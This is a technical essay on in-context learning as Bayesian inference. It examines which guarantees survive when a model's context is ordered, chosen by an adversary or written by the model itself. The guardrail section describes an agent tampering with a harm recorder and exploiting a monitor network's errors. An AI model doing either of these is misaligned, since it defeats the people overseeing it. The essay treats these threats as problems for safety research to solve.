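# In-context learning when the evidence is ordered, adversarial or produced by the model itself

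## In-context learning as Bayesian inference, and what it assumes

In-context learning is a language model's ability to adapt to a task from the text in its context, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The context is all the text the model reads before its next output, including its own earlier outputs. From the context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training has the narrower aim of adjusting the weights, over very large collections of text, so that the tokens that came next get high probability. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the context and predicts again.

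Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give an example in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The context contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the unfinished line "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although the context never names nationality as the task and "a physicist" would also be grammatical. The two finished lines are demonstrations, meaning worked examples of a task, and they are enough to identify the task here.

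A popular explanation of in-context learning is that the model behaves roughly like a Bayesian statistician who infers a hidden task from the examples. Much of people's confidence in in-context learning comes from this explanation. The mathematics behind it mostly assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, that nobody picked them to mislead, and that the model did not write them. The context of a software agent some hours into a job breaks all of these assumptions, and it is far from obvious which of the Bayesian guarantees still apply.

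### The Bayesian view

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning. They assume that each document is generated by first drawing a latent task (their word is "concept"), such as "short biography", and then drawing text to fit it. The latent task is a hidden variable that determines what text tends to follow what. The model is trained only on the documents, without the latent tasks. But because biographies and recipes continue differently, a predictor that infers the latent task will predict better than one that does not, so training for prediction rewards inferring the task.

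The ideal predictor for such text is

$$p(y \mid c) = \int p(y \mid \theta, c)\; p(\theta \mid c)\; d\theta .$$

Here $c$ is the context, $y$ is a candidate for the next output and $\theta$ is a latent task. The factor $p(y \mid \theta, c)$ is the probability of $y$ given the context if the task were $\theta$. The factor $p(\theta \mid c)$ is the posterior, the probability of $\theta$ after reading the context. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to $p(\theta)\,p(c \mid \theta)$, the prior probability of the task times the probability of the context under that task. The integral averages the predictions of all tasks, weighted by their posterior probability, to give the posterior predictive $p(y \mid c)$. In the Curie example, the posterior might start spread over occupations, birthplaces and nationalities, and two lines later be almost entirely on nationalities.

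The usual argument that a trained network should come close to this ideal uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what came next. In base 2 the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives three. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) restates the result that, if tasks and examples come from the assumed process, the posterior predictive has a lower expected log loss than any other predictor. A network with enough capacity and data, trained to minimise log loss, should therefore approach the posterior predictive.

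In small settings where the exact Bayesian answer can be computed, trained networks closely match it. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained 12-layer transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) on lists of inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule, which was drawn from one of two families with equal probability. As the number of examples grew, the network's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian answer, as did the coefficients recovered from its predictions. This is good evidence that a transformer can do Bayesian inference in context, but weaker evidence that language models do, because these networks were trained on exactly the mixture of tasks they were tested on.

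Xie and colleagues study prompts, which differ from ordinary documents. A biography runs from name to nationality to occupation, whereas the prompt above jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable under any task and add noise to the inference. Suppose the true task is $\theta^*$ and a rival is $\theta$. After $n$ demonstrations, Bayes' rule has multiplied the rival's weight, relative to that of $\theta^*$, by $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the log of the ratio of the demonstrations' probability under $\theta$ to their probability under $\theta^*$, divided by $n$. If the tokens inside each demonstration provide more evidence against the rival than the noise from the jumps can offset, $r_n(\theta)$ converges to a negative value and the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. When that holds for every rival, the model's top prediction becomes the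 best possible one as $n$ goes to infinity.

The theorem needs two strong assumptions. The network must have learned the distribution of its training text exactly, and $\theta^*$ must be among the tasks behind that text. The theorem therefore does not cover misspecified Bayesian models, whose hypotheses do not include the process that produced the data. The same paper also describes experiments on a toy corpus of about 10 million tokens, built from five latent tasks. Transformers trained on it learned in context, and did better with more and longer demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the corpus contained a single task, and also on test tasks from outside the original five, as the theory would predict. Rearranging the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

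### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability is the same in every order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of patients in a randomised drug trial, whose design ensures that nothing about the drug depends on who came first. The assumption applies to whole examples. Ye and Namkoong (2024) point out in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* that nobody expects it to hold between tokens, because shuffling the words of a sentence ruins it, while swapping two complete question-and-answer pairs may make no important difference.

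The link to Bayesian inference is a theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. In words: an endless exchangeable sequence behaves exactly as if someone had first drawn a hidden parameter at random and had then drawn every item independently, with probabilities that the parameter fixes. In symbols,

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \theta)\; \pi(\theta)\, d\theta ,$$

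where $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the first $n$ items, $\theta$ is the hidden parameter, $\pi(\theta)$ is its prior and $p(y_i \mid \theta)$ is the probability of item $i$ once $\theta$ is fixed. A product has the same value in any order, so order drops out. The theorem matters for language models because nobody has to write down a prior. Ye and Namkoong stress that if a model's predictions for a sequence of examples are exchangeable, the model already is a Bayesian one, with some prior implicit in its predictions.

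Suppose a coin's chance of heads, $f$, is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 initially equally likely, and ten tosses give seven heads. Each order of seven heads and three tails has the same probability, $\int_0^1 f^7(1-f)^3\,df = 1/1320$. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* shows that after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$. This is 8/12 for both HTHHTHHHTH and HHHHHHHTTT, though a person who saw the second sequence might suspect that the chance of heads had changed after the seventh toss.

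Now skip the eleventh toss and ask about the twelfth. If the eleventh is heads (probability 8/12), the formula moves to 9/13; if it is tails (4/12), to 8/13. The average is $\frac{8}{12}\cdot\frac{9}{13}+\frac{4}{12}\cdot\frac{8}{13}=\frac{104}{156}$, which is 8/12 again. This is the predictive martingale property: given the data so far, the next item and any later item have the same predicted distribution,

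$$p(y_{n+1}=y \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) = p(y_{n+k}=y \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1 .$$

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, because swapping positions $n+1$ and $n+k$ changes no probability. The converse is false, so the martingale property is somewhat weaker, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines a version of it on a model's own successive answers without assuming exchangeability. Falck and colleagues explain why the property matters. If a model generates data for the missing patients in a trial and then conditions on that data, it gains no new information about the drug, so its predictions should not shift on average. If they do, the model is treating its own output as new evidence.

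### What the view promises

Order invariance is the most direct consequence of the Bayesian view. Fan notes that under exchangeability the posterior depends only on which demonstrations the context contains and how often each occurs. In the drug trial, an analysis would be useless if its result changed with the order in which a clerk entered the patients. The Bayesian view rules out such order dependence for the ideal predictor.

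People also expect more demonstrations to concentrate the posterior on the true task. Xie and colleagues proved this convergence, which requires the true task to be among the hypotheses and the demonstrations to distinguish it from the alternatives.

Regret is the extra total log loss that a predictor incurs compared with a chosen reference predictor. For independent draws from a finite set of symbols, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard Bayesian predictor whose expected regret, relative to a predictor that knows the true probabilities, grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, so the expected regret per draw goes to zero. The paper also shows that a model can have low total regret even if its predictions change slightly when the examples are reordered.

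The last promise is that a user can measure the model's uncertainty. The user gives it the results for the first 50 patients of a 100-patient trial, has it generate the other 50, records the success rate, and repeats this many times. If the success rates vary widely, the model's uncertainty about the drug is high, and data from more real patients would help. This differs from uncertainty about one patient, which remains even when the drug's success rate is known exactly. Ye and Namkoong show that for an exchangeable model, the distribution of success rates over long simulated futures is the posterior, because the hidden parameter in de Finetti's theorem is the long-run pattern of the sequence. This interpretation isn't justified without exchangeability or something close to it. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025), which splits a model's uncertainty into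 such parts, therefore includes methods for pushing the model towards exchangeability.

### How real contexts depart from the assumption

In many contexts, order carries information. If a user asks an assistant for a formal letter and, two messages later, for a casual one, the user now wants the casual letter, whereas the opposite order would mean they want the formal one. An assistant that gave the same answer in both cases would get one of them wrong.

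In other cases, someone chose the examples. For instance, a seller pastes in twenty customer reviews and asks for a fair summary of opinion. The reviews are genuine, but all twenty are glowing because the seller left out the rest. Their order doesn't matter here. The error comes from computing the factor $p(c \mid \theta)$ in Bayes' rule as though the reviews were random draws, when the seller selected them.

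Often the model also wrote the examples itself. For example, a coding assistant might get a function's name wrong in the first file it writes and repeat the mistake in later files. By the tenth file, its context holds nine uses of the wrong name. These look like independent observations, but they carry no information about what the function is called because they are all copies of one guess.

### Bayesian without being exchangeable

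Bayesian reasoning can still work when observations are not exchangeable. Suppose a dealer has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time. The dealer starts with either coin at random and, before each later toss, swaps coins with probability 10%. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state (the coin in use) changes from step to step with fixed probabilities and each state produces visible outputs with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows the set-up and applies Bayes' rule after every toss will put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 0.19 after seven heads followed by three tails, and at about 0.81 after three tails followed by seven heads. The observer with the uniform prior answers 8/12 both times. Both observers apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the second observer's model is misspecified because it includes no hypothesis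 in which the dealer swaps coins.

The predictive martingale property fails for the observer who is right. After the first sequence, that observer gives heads a probability of 0.19 on toss eleven and 0.26 on toss twelve, because the dealer may swap coins in between. So failing a test of this property is evidence against Bayesian reasoning only if the data were exchangeable.

A different property survives. Under the belief martingale property, a coherent reasoner's expected future probability for a fixed claim equals its present probability. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, derive it in one line from the law of total probability. Let $y$ run over everything the reasoner might observe next, and let $\theta$ be the claim:

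$$\sum_y p(\theta \mid y)\,p(y) = p(\theta) .$$

The line doesn't refer to order, so the property also holds for the dealer's observer. A worked example uses a coin that is equally likely to be fair or of unknown bias. Five heads in a row raise the probability of "unknown bias" to about 0.84. A sixth head, with probability 0.80, would raise it to 0.90; a tail, with probability 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. The likely small gain and the unlikely large loss cancel, so the expected value stays at 0.84. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the idea its plain-language name. It means that nobody can coherently expect to be persuaded in a particular direction.

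That definition applies only to fixed claims, such as "The dealer held the 90% coin on the first toss." The claim "The dealer is holding the 90% coin now" refers to a new moment after every toss, so its probability can drift predictably without incoherence.

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) test whether language models satisfy the belief property by checking whether a model's starting opinion predicts which way its opinion will move. They find that it commonly does, which violates the property. Falck and colleagues find that models also violate the predictive property on exchangeable data.

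The original Bayesian account of in-context learning already used hidden Markov models. Xie and colleagues generate their training documents from a mixture of them, one for each latent task. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) makes the relation explicit by treating de Finetti's formula as the zero-memory case of a more general representation, in which each component can be a process that depends on its recent past. This complicates the result from the toy corpus. The four demonstrations were drawn independently once the task was fixed, but under the training distribution each one depends on what came before it, so an exact Bayesian predictor for that corpus could also give somewhat different answers to different orderings. The experiment does not show how much of the 10 to 40% swing comes from this legitimate dependence on order and how much from the network's error.

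Fan treats the position effects of real transformers as deviations from the ideal predictor, which is correct for tasks where position is irrelevant. Chlon and colleagues are more careful, averaging over orderings only when reordering leaves the task unchanged. In a control where the first demonstration is the relevant one, they treat its position as part of the task.

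## Theory: which guarantees survive ordered or adversarial data

Order invariance and the use of simulated futures to measure a model's uncertainty both require exchangeability. So does a theorem in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*. The paper's method estimates the part of the uncertainty that more data could not remove, by adding extra questions to the context and averaging over the model's answers. The theorem guarantees that this estimate is never too low, but only for a model that is Bayesian in de Finetti's sense, which ordinary prompting does not ensure.

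Other guarantees use different assumptions. Some hold for data in any order, and a few hold even for data that an enemy picked.

### A bound on total log loss

Take a Bayesian with a list of hypotheses, where hypothesis $h$ has prior $\pi(h)$ and gives the sequence $y_{1:n}$ the probability $p_h(y_{1:n})$. A hypothesis can use order in any way, so the dealer who swaps coins is a legitimate $h$. The Bayesian's own probability for the sequence is a weighted sum (a mixture) over the list, and a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them:

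$$p(y_{1:n}) = \sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,p_{h'}(y_{1:n}) \;\ge\; \pi(h)\,p_h(y_{1:n}),$$

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n}) \;\le\; -\log_2 p_h(y_{1:n}) + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)} .$$

The left side of the second line is the Bayesian's total log loss, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities assigned at each step. So the regret relative to $h$ is at most $\log_2(1/\pi(h))$. If $h$ has a prior of 1/1000, the bound is about 10 bits in total, whether the sequence has a hundred items or ten million.

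The derivation relies on no assumption about where the data came from, so the bound does not require exchangeability and holds even if an adversary who knows the prior chooses the sequence.

This guarantee compares the Bayesian only with hypotheses on the list, though. On the sequence HHHHHHHTTT, the observer with a uniform prior over fixed coins loses 10.4 bits, and the observer who knows that the dealer swaps coins loses 6.7. In the long run half the tosses are heads, so the first observer ends up predicting 1/2 every time and losing one bit per toss. That is at least 0.19 bits more than the informed observer loses on average, so after 10,000 tosses the difference is about 1,900 bits or more. If the first observer had given the swapping dealer a prior probability of 1/1000, the difference could never have exceeded 10 bits.

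The bound also limits only the total loss, so the whole loss can fall on one step. Suppose a wrong hypothesis with prior 0.999 agrees with the right one for 10,000 steps and then disagrees. At step 10,001, a Bayesian predictor still gives the wrong hypothesis a weight of 99.9%. It loses up to 10 bits on that step and none afterwards, which is excellent by the standard of total log loss. But that one error could be serious if step 10,001 is where an agent decides whether to delete a directory. An adversary who controls the context can choose when the disagreement occurs.

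Finally, the comparison uses only the sequence that occurred. If a predictor's outputs influence later data, following $h$ from the start might have led to a different sequence, and the bound does not account for that difference. The bound also does not settle whether a model's own outputs should count as data.

### The true hypothesis rarely loses its weight

Predicting a sequence well is different from believing the truth about its source. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a separate guarantee for belief, which holds for data with any kind of dependence. If the data come from $h^*$, one of the hypotheses being considered, the chance that the posterior of $h^*$ ever falls below $d$ times its prior is at most $d$. For example, with a prior of 1/1000 and $d = 1/100$, the posterior has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping below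 1 in 100,000.

The proof follows the inverse of the posterior, $W_t = 1/p(h^* \mid y_{1:t})$. When item $y$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of $h^*$ by $p_{h^*}(y \mid y_{1:t})/p(y \mid y_{1:t})$, so it multiplies $W_t$ by the reciprocal. Averaging over the next item, which by assumption follows $p_{h^*}$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t}] = W_t \sum_{y} p_{h^*}(y \mid y_{1:t})\,\frac{p(y \mid y_{1:t})}{p_{h^*}(y \mid y_{1:t})} \;\le\; W_t ,$$

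where the sum runs over the items that are possible under $h^*$. The factors of $p_{h^*}$ cancel and leave a sum of probabilities, which is at most 1. So $W_t$ never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at $W_0$ has at most a $W_0/\lambda$ chance of ever reaching $\lambda$. Here $W_0 = 1/\pi(h^*)$, and setting $\lambda = 1/(d\,\pi(h^*))$ gives the result.

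Every probability in the proof is conditional on the whole past, so the proof allows any dependence on order. It does require the next item to follow $p_{h^*}$, and an adversary breaks that assumption. Suppose half of all buyers like a product, but the seller pastes in twenty glowing reviews. A reader starts with equal belief in two hypotheses, that half of buyers like it and that 90% do. After the twenty reviews, the true hypothesis has a posterior of about 1 in 127,000. If the reviews were random draws, the chance of the posterior ever falling that low would be at most 1 in 64,000, but the seller can make it happen every time by pasting in only glowing reviews.

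A reader who suspects the seller of hiding bad reviews does better. Suppose the reader assigns a 10% prior probability, regardless of the product's quality, to the seller showing only favourable reviews. If the seller does this, glowing reviews are certain and carry no information about quality, so the hypothesis that half of buyers like the product ends with a posterior of 32% instead of 1 in 127,000. When the reader's prior includes the adversary's method, the adversary is just another source of data and the theorem applies again. This requires the reader to have thought of the method, or something close to it, beforehand.

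Even without an adversary, the guarantee for dependent data is weaker than the one for independent data. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior of the true hypothesis converges to 1 if the items are drawn independently from that hypothesis, its prior is positive, and no two hypotheses are identical. If the items are dependent, the posterior may drop early and never recover. In their example, the first item is a 1 with probability $d$ under the true hypothesis and with certainty under a rival, and both hypotheses predict fair coin flips from then on. If the first item is a 1, the posterior of the true hypothesis drops to nearly $d$ times its prior (when that prior is small), and no later item can change it.

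### Using the bounds to limit harm

Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the probability of harm is too high. The true probability is unknown because the true theory of the world is unknown. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory. A vote could overrule that member. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate is safe, but it would let almost any member veto any action, so the guardrail needs a way to choose which members to exclude.

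For independent data, the harm estimate comes from the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm, so the estimate is at least the true probability. The theorem guarantees this from some point onwards but does not identify that point.

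For dependent data, one method ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $d\,\pi(h^*)$, the true theory $h^*$ stays in this set at all times with probability at least $1-d$. As long as it does, the highest harm estimate in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The method is cautious because $\alpha$ has to be so small. With a prior of 1/1000 on the true theory and $d = 5\%$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, so a theory with hardly any support can still block an action.

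Their experiment has the same problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options whose average rewards depend on a hidden list of ten binary digits, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. The agent's choices depend on what it has learned, so the data are not independent. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, guardrails with a very small $\alpha$ rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Guardrails with $\alpha$ close to 1 rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. Those with intermediate values performed much like a guardrail that simply used the posterior predictive probability of harm, which has no such guarantee. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at first, so for $d = 5\%$ the theorem again requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005, well within the range where guardrails rejected almost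 every action.

A correct estimate of the chance of harm at each step would not be enough to prevent harm either. A guardrail that used the true theory and allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of harm still let many explosions happen. If every action carried the full 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps would be 93%.

The same paper raises a problem closer to deception. One theory is "this signal means that harm occurred", and another is "this signal means that someone recorded harm". While the recorder works, both theories predict the same observations, so data cannot change their relative weight. If an agent tampers with the recorder, the observations start to favour the wrong theory. A cautious guardrail could still block the first act of tampering, provided both theories remain in the set and the correct one counts tampering as harm.

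### When no hypothesis is right

All of the results about belief assume that the true source is among the hypotheses. If it is not, and the data are independent draws from it, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from that source. Relative entropy is the expected extra log loss per item from using a hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. The uniform-prior observer of the coin-swapping dealer behaves similarly, although those tosses are dependent. This observer becomes ever more certain of a single fair coin, which has the right long-run frequency but misses everything predictable about the next toss.

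A misspecified Bayesian has no internal signal that every hypothesis is wrong, because the posterior probabilities must sum to 1 regardless. If two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may not settle at all. Bengio and colleagues describe an observer who watches a fair coin but considers only two biased coins, with opposite biases. If those biases are 90% heads and 90% tails, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin by 9 and each tail divides them by 9, so the log of the odds is a random walk. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is common and gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one. The observer will swing between near-certainty in one coin and near-certainty in the other infinitely often.

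These tosses are exchangeable, so misspecification can occur even when exchangeability holds. Long contexts often involve both problems. A model that treats a changing conversation as a fixed task is misspecified because the order matters. An adversary can make things worse by changing the source over time, because the averages that define the "closest" hypothesis may then never converge. The bound on total log loss still holds in all these cases, but it only guarantees that the Bayesian predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis it considers, even if all of them predict badly.

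### From the ideal Bayesian to a trained network

The results so far describe someone who applies Bayes' rule exactly. A language model approximates this through training, and the quality of the approximation is an average. Chlon and colleagues give the relation as an identity. Let $b_t$ be the Bayesian's prediction at step $t$, $q_t$ the network's, $L_n$ the total log loss over $n$ steps and $H_t$ the context so far. If the data come from the Bayesian's own assumed process $B$,

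$$\mathbb{E}_B\big[L_n(q) - L_n(b)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{H_t \sim B}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(b_t(\cdot \mid H_t)\,\|\,q_t(\cdot \mid H_t)\big).$$

Each KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy) term is the network's expected excess loss at one step, averaged over the contexts that the process tends to produce.

This average can be small for real models. Chlon and colleagues had two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, predict a sequence of zeros and ones. With 256 earlier symbols in the context, the excess was 0.020 bits for the 7B model and 0.011 bits for the 14B model. With four, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These results apply only to contexts drawn from the test process.

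A network can have an average excess of 0.01 bits and still have an excess of 100 bits on 1 context in 10,000, if it is perfect on the rest. On those contexts, it gives the correct continuation a probability about $2^{100}$ times too low. The average does guarantee that no more than 1 in 10,000 contexts are that bad, but only when contexts are drawn from the training distribution. An attacker can instead search for the rare contexts on which the model fails. Ordinary use can also produce contexts that resemble little in the training text, such as a long record of an agent's own mistakes.

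The theory does not cover adversarial or unusual contexts. Networks may still do well on them, since training text contains plenty of lies, corrections and changes of subject, and a network may generalise well to contexts it has never seen. But low training loss is not evidence that it does, so this has to be tested by experiment. Bengio and colleagues list the same gap among their open problems. Their guardrail would need a neural network to estimate the posterior, and the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit that network's errors.

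Chlon and colleagues cap the loss by scoring a mixture of the network's prediction (99%) and a uniform guess (1%). The figures above are for this mixture. Mixing adds at most 0.0145 bits to the expected loss at each step. With two possible symbols, it also caps the expected excess loss at about 7.6 bits in every context, including adversarial ones. It doesn't change which answer the model favors, so a model that puts 99% on the wrong answer still gives that answer.

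### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids this gap by assuming nothing about the network. It uses any model's outputs to build a set of candidate answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. In a simple version, the user takes 99 past questions with known answers and scores each true answer by how badly it fits the model, for example one minus the probability the model gave it. For a new question, the set includes every candidate whose score is no higher than the 90th smallest of those 99 scores. If all 100 questions are exchangeable, the new true answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores (ignoring ties), so the set contains it at least 90% of the time. A bad model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are large.

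That argument uses exchangeability in an essential way. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate what happens without it. They give past example $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, so that the threshold can depend more on recent examples, and prove that

$$\text{coverage gap} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i} .$$

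The coverage gap is how far coverage falls below the target. $Z$ is the whole sequence including the new case, $Z^i$ is that sequence with the new case and example $i$ swapped, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For exchangeable data every distance is zero, so the weights don't reduce coverage. Otherwise the loss of coverage depends on how much a single swap changes the distribution.

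Suppose the examples are independent, their distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and the weights shrink by a factor $\rho$ with each step into the past. The gap is then at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, that is two percentage points, so with a 90% target, at least 88% is still guaranteed. If the distribution jumped $k$ steps ago and has been stable since, the gap is at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho = 0.99$, this bound is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300, so the guarantee is weakest just after the jump.

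Barber and colleagues also tested the method on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes against a target of 90%, and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, which is good evidence that the order caused the shortfall. The weighted intervals were somewhat wider, as expected when the same fitting method has to cover more outcomes. A weighted version that also fitted the model mainly to recent data covered 89.3%, with intervals narrower than the ordinary ones.

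The user must fix the weights in advance or use a more complicated bound that accounts for their dependence on the data. The user must also have some idea of how the data drift, since the formula contains distances that nobody observes. If the new case resembles nothing in the past, the bound is useless, and Barber and colleagues note that no method could guarantee coverage in that case without further assumptions. An adversary who writes the new case can create this situation.

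### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop assumptions about the data altogether and use feedback instead. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate, such as 10%. The method builds each set with a working rate $\alpha_t$, checks whether the set missed the true answer ($\mathrm{err}_t = 1$) or not ($\mathrm{err}_t = 0$), and updates

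$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers the working rate and makes the next set larger, while a success makes it slightly smaller. For every sequence of data, the number of misses $M_T$ in the first $T$ steps stays close to the target number $\alpha T$:

$$\left| M_T - \alpha T \right| \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma} .$$

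The proof first shows that the working rate $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so it cannot miss and the rate rises again. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the rate falls. The rate equals its starting value plus $\gamma$ times the running total of past deviations, so that total is bounded too.

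Like the bound on total log loss, this result holds on adversarial data but limits only totals. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 10\%$ and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, the right side is 181. The bound therefore allows any sequence of errors for the first 181 steps, so it guarantees nothing for an agent that finishes its job in 100. It holds the error rate to within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 steps. Even in the long run, a method could have exactly 90% coverage by including every possible answer on nine steps out of ten and none on the tenth. An adversary could also make the misses fall on the steps that matter most. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds errors over shorter stretches, but the bound on coverage itself requires the distribution of scores to be smooth.

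In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) calculate how much this protection degrades prediction sets when the data are independent. If a predictor has exactly 90% coverage at every step, its number of misses over a million independent steps will typically differ from the expected 100,000 by about 300. The bound above allows a deviation of only 181. To offset chance deviations and stay within the bound, a method must make some sets too large or too small. In general, suppose the error rate over $T$ steps must stay within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target. For $\beta$ up to 1/2, a method can satisfy this on every sequence and still match the rate at which ordinary conformal prediction learns from independent data. For larger $\beta$, the accumulated error must grow like $T^{\beta}$. The method proposed in the paper uses ordinary conformal sets and overrides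 them only when the long-run limit requires it.

Small changes to the algorithm can also remove the guarantee. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) tests a related update that clips the working parameter to its permitted range. In simulations with an adversarial shift, the clipped version lost coverage and didn't recover after conditions returned to normal. This happens because clipping erases the running total used in the proof, which records the past misses that the method still has to make up for.

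### Conformal guarantees for language models and agents

Recent work applies these methods to language models mostly in settings where the data drift and feedback is available. *Green SARC* (2026), a system for controlling the cost and carbon use of AI agents, calibrated its bounds on short conversations and then used them on long ones. With a fixed threshold, the bounds were much too loose, covering 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%. Adaptive conformal inference reduced coverage to 90.0%. *CAS* (2026) uses the same method in a search agent whose decision rule keeps changing during training, so the data are not exchangeable.

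Feedback is harder to get when an agent is working alone. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) counts a trajectory, a run of several steps, as covered only if every step's set contains the true label. Nobody knows the true labels while the agent is running, so the misses that adaptive conformal inference needs for its update can't be observed. A deployed system can instead pass other cases to a person, such as a step whose set does not contain exactly one answer, but the rate of such cases generally differs from the rate of misses.

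Coverage at each step also gives little information about the run as a whole. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) stress that an agent's errors are correlated because each step depends on its earlier outputs. If a run has ten steps with 90% coverage each, all ten sets are correct in 35% of runs when the misses are independent, 90% when they always occur together, and 0% when each run has exactly one. In the paper's experiments, with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

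One solution is to treat the whole run as a single data point, as *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) does to find the step where a failed run went wrong. It learns a threshold from earlier failed runs whose decisive error is known. For a new run, it outputs a stretch of consecutive steps that contains the error at a chosen rate, so a user can roll the agent back to before the error. The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. For an agent doing similar jobs under stable conditions, this is far more reasonable than assuming that the steps are exchangeable, but it fails if the model or the jobs change, or if someone designs a run to mislead.

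## Theory: why a model's own outputs are not evidence

The bounds so far do not determine how a model should treat text it wrote. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, argue that a model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. In their opening example, a customer asks an imagined fast-food assistant what is on the menu, and the assistant guesses cheeseburgers. The customer says the menu has tacos and the assistant agrees, but when asked again, it answers cheeseburgers.

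### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of many such rounds. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The model can predict the expert accurately. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened, and once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

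Now the model takes the expert's place and samples a box from its own prediction, say box 1. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box opened and $o$ what is inside. If the model conditions on its own pick as it did on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0} = 1 .$$

If the model had picked box 2, it would have predicted with equal certainty that the prize was there. It always predicts a prize, but half the time the box it picks contains a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

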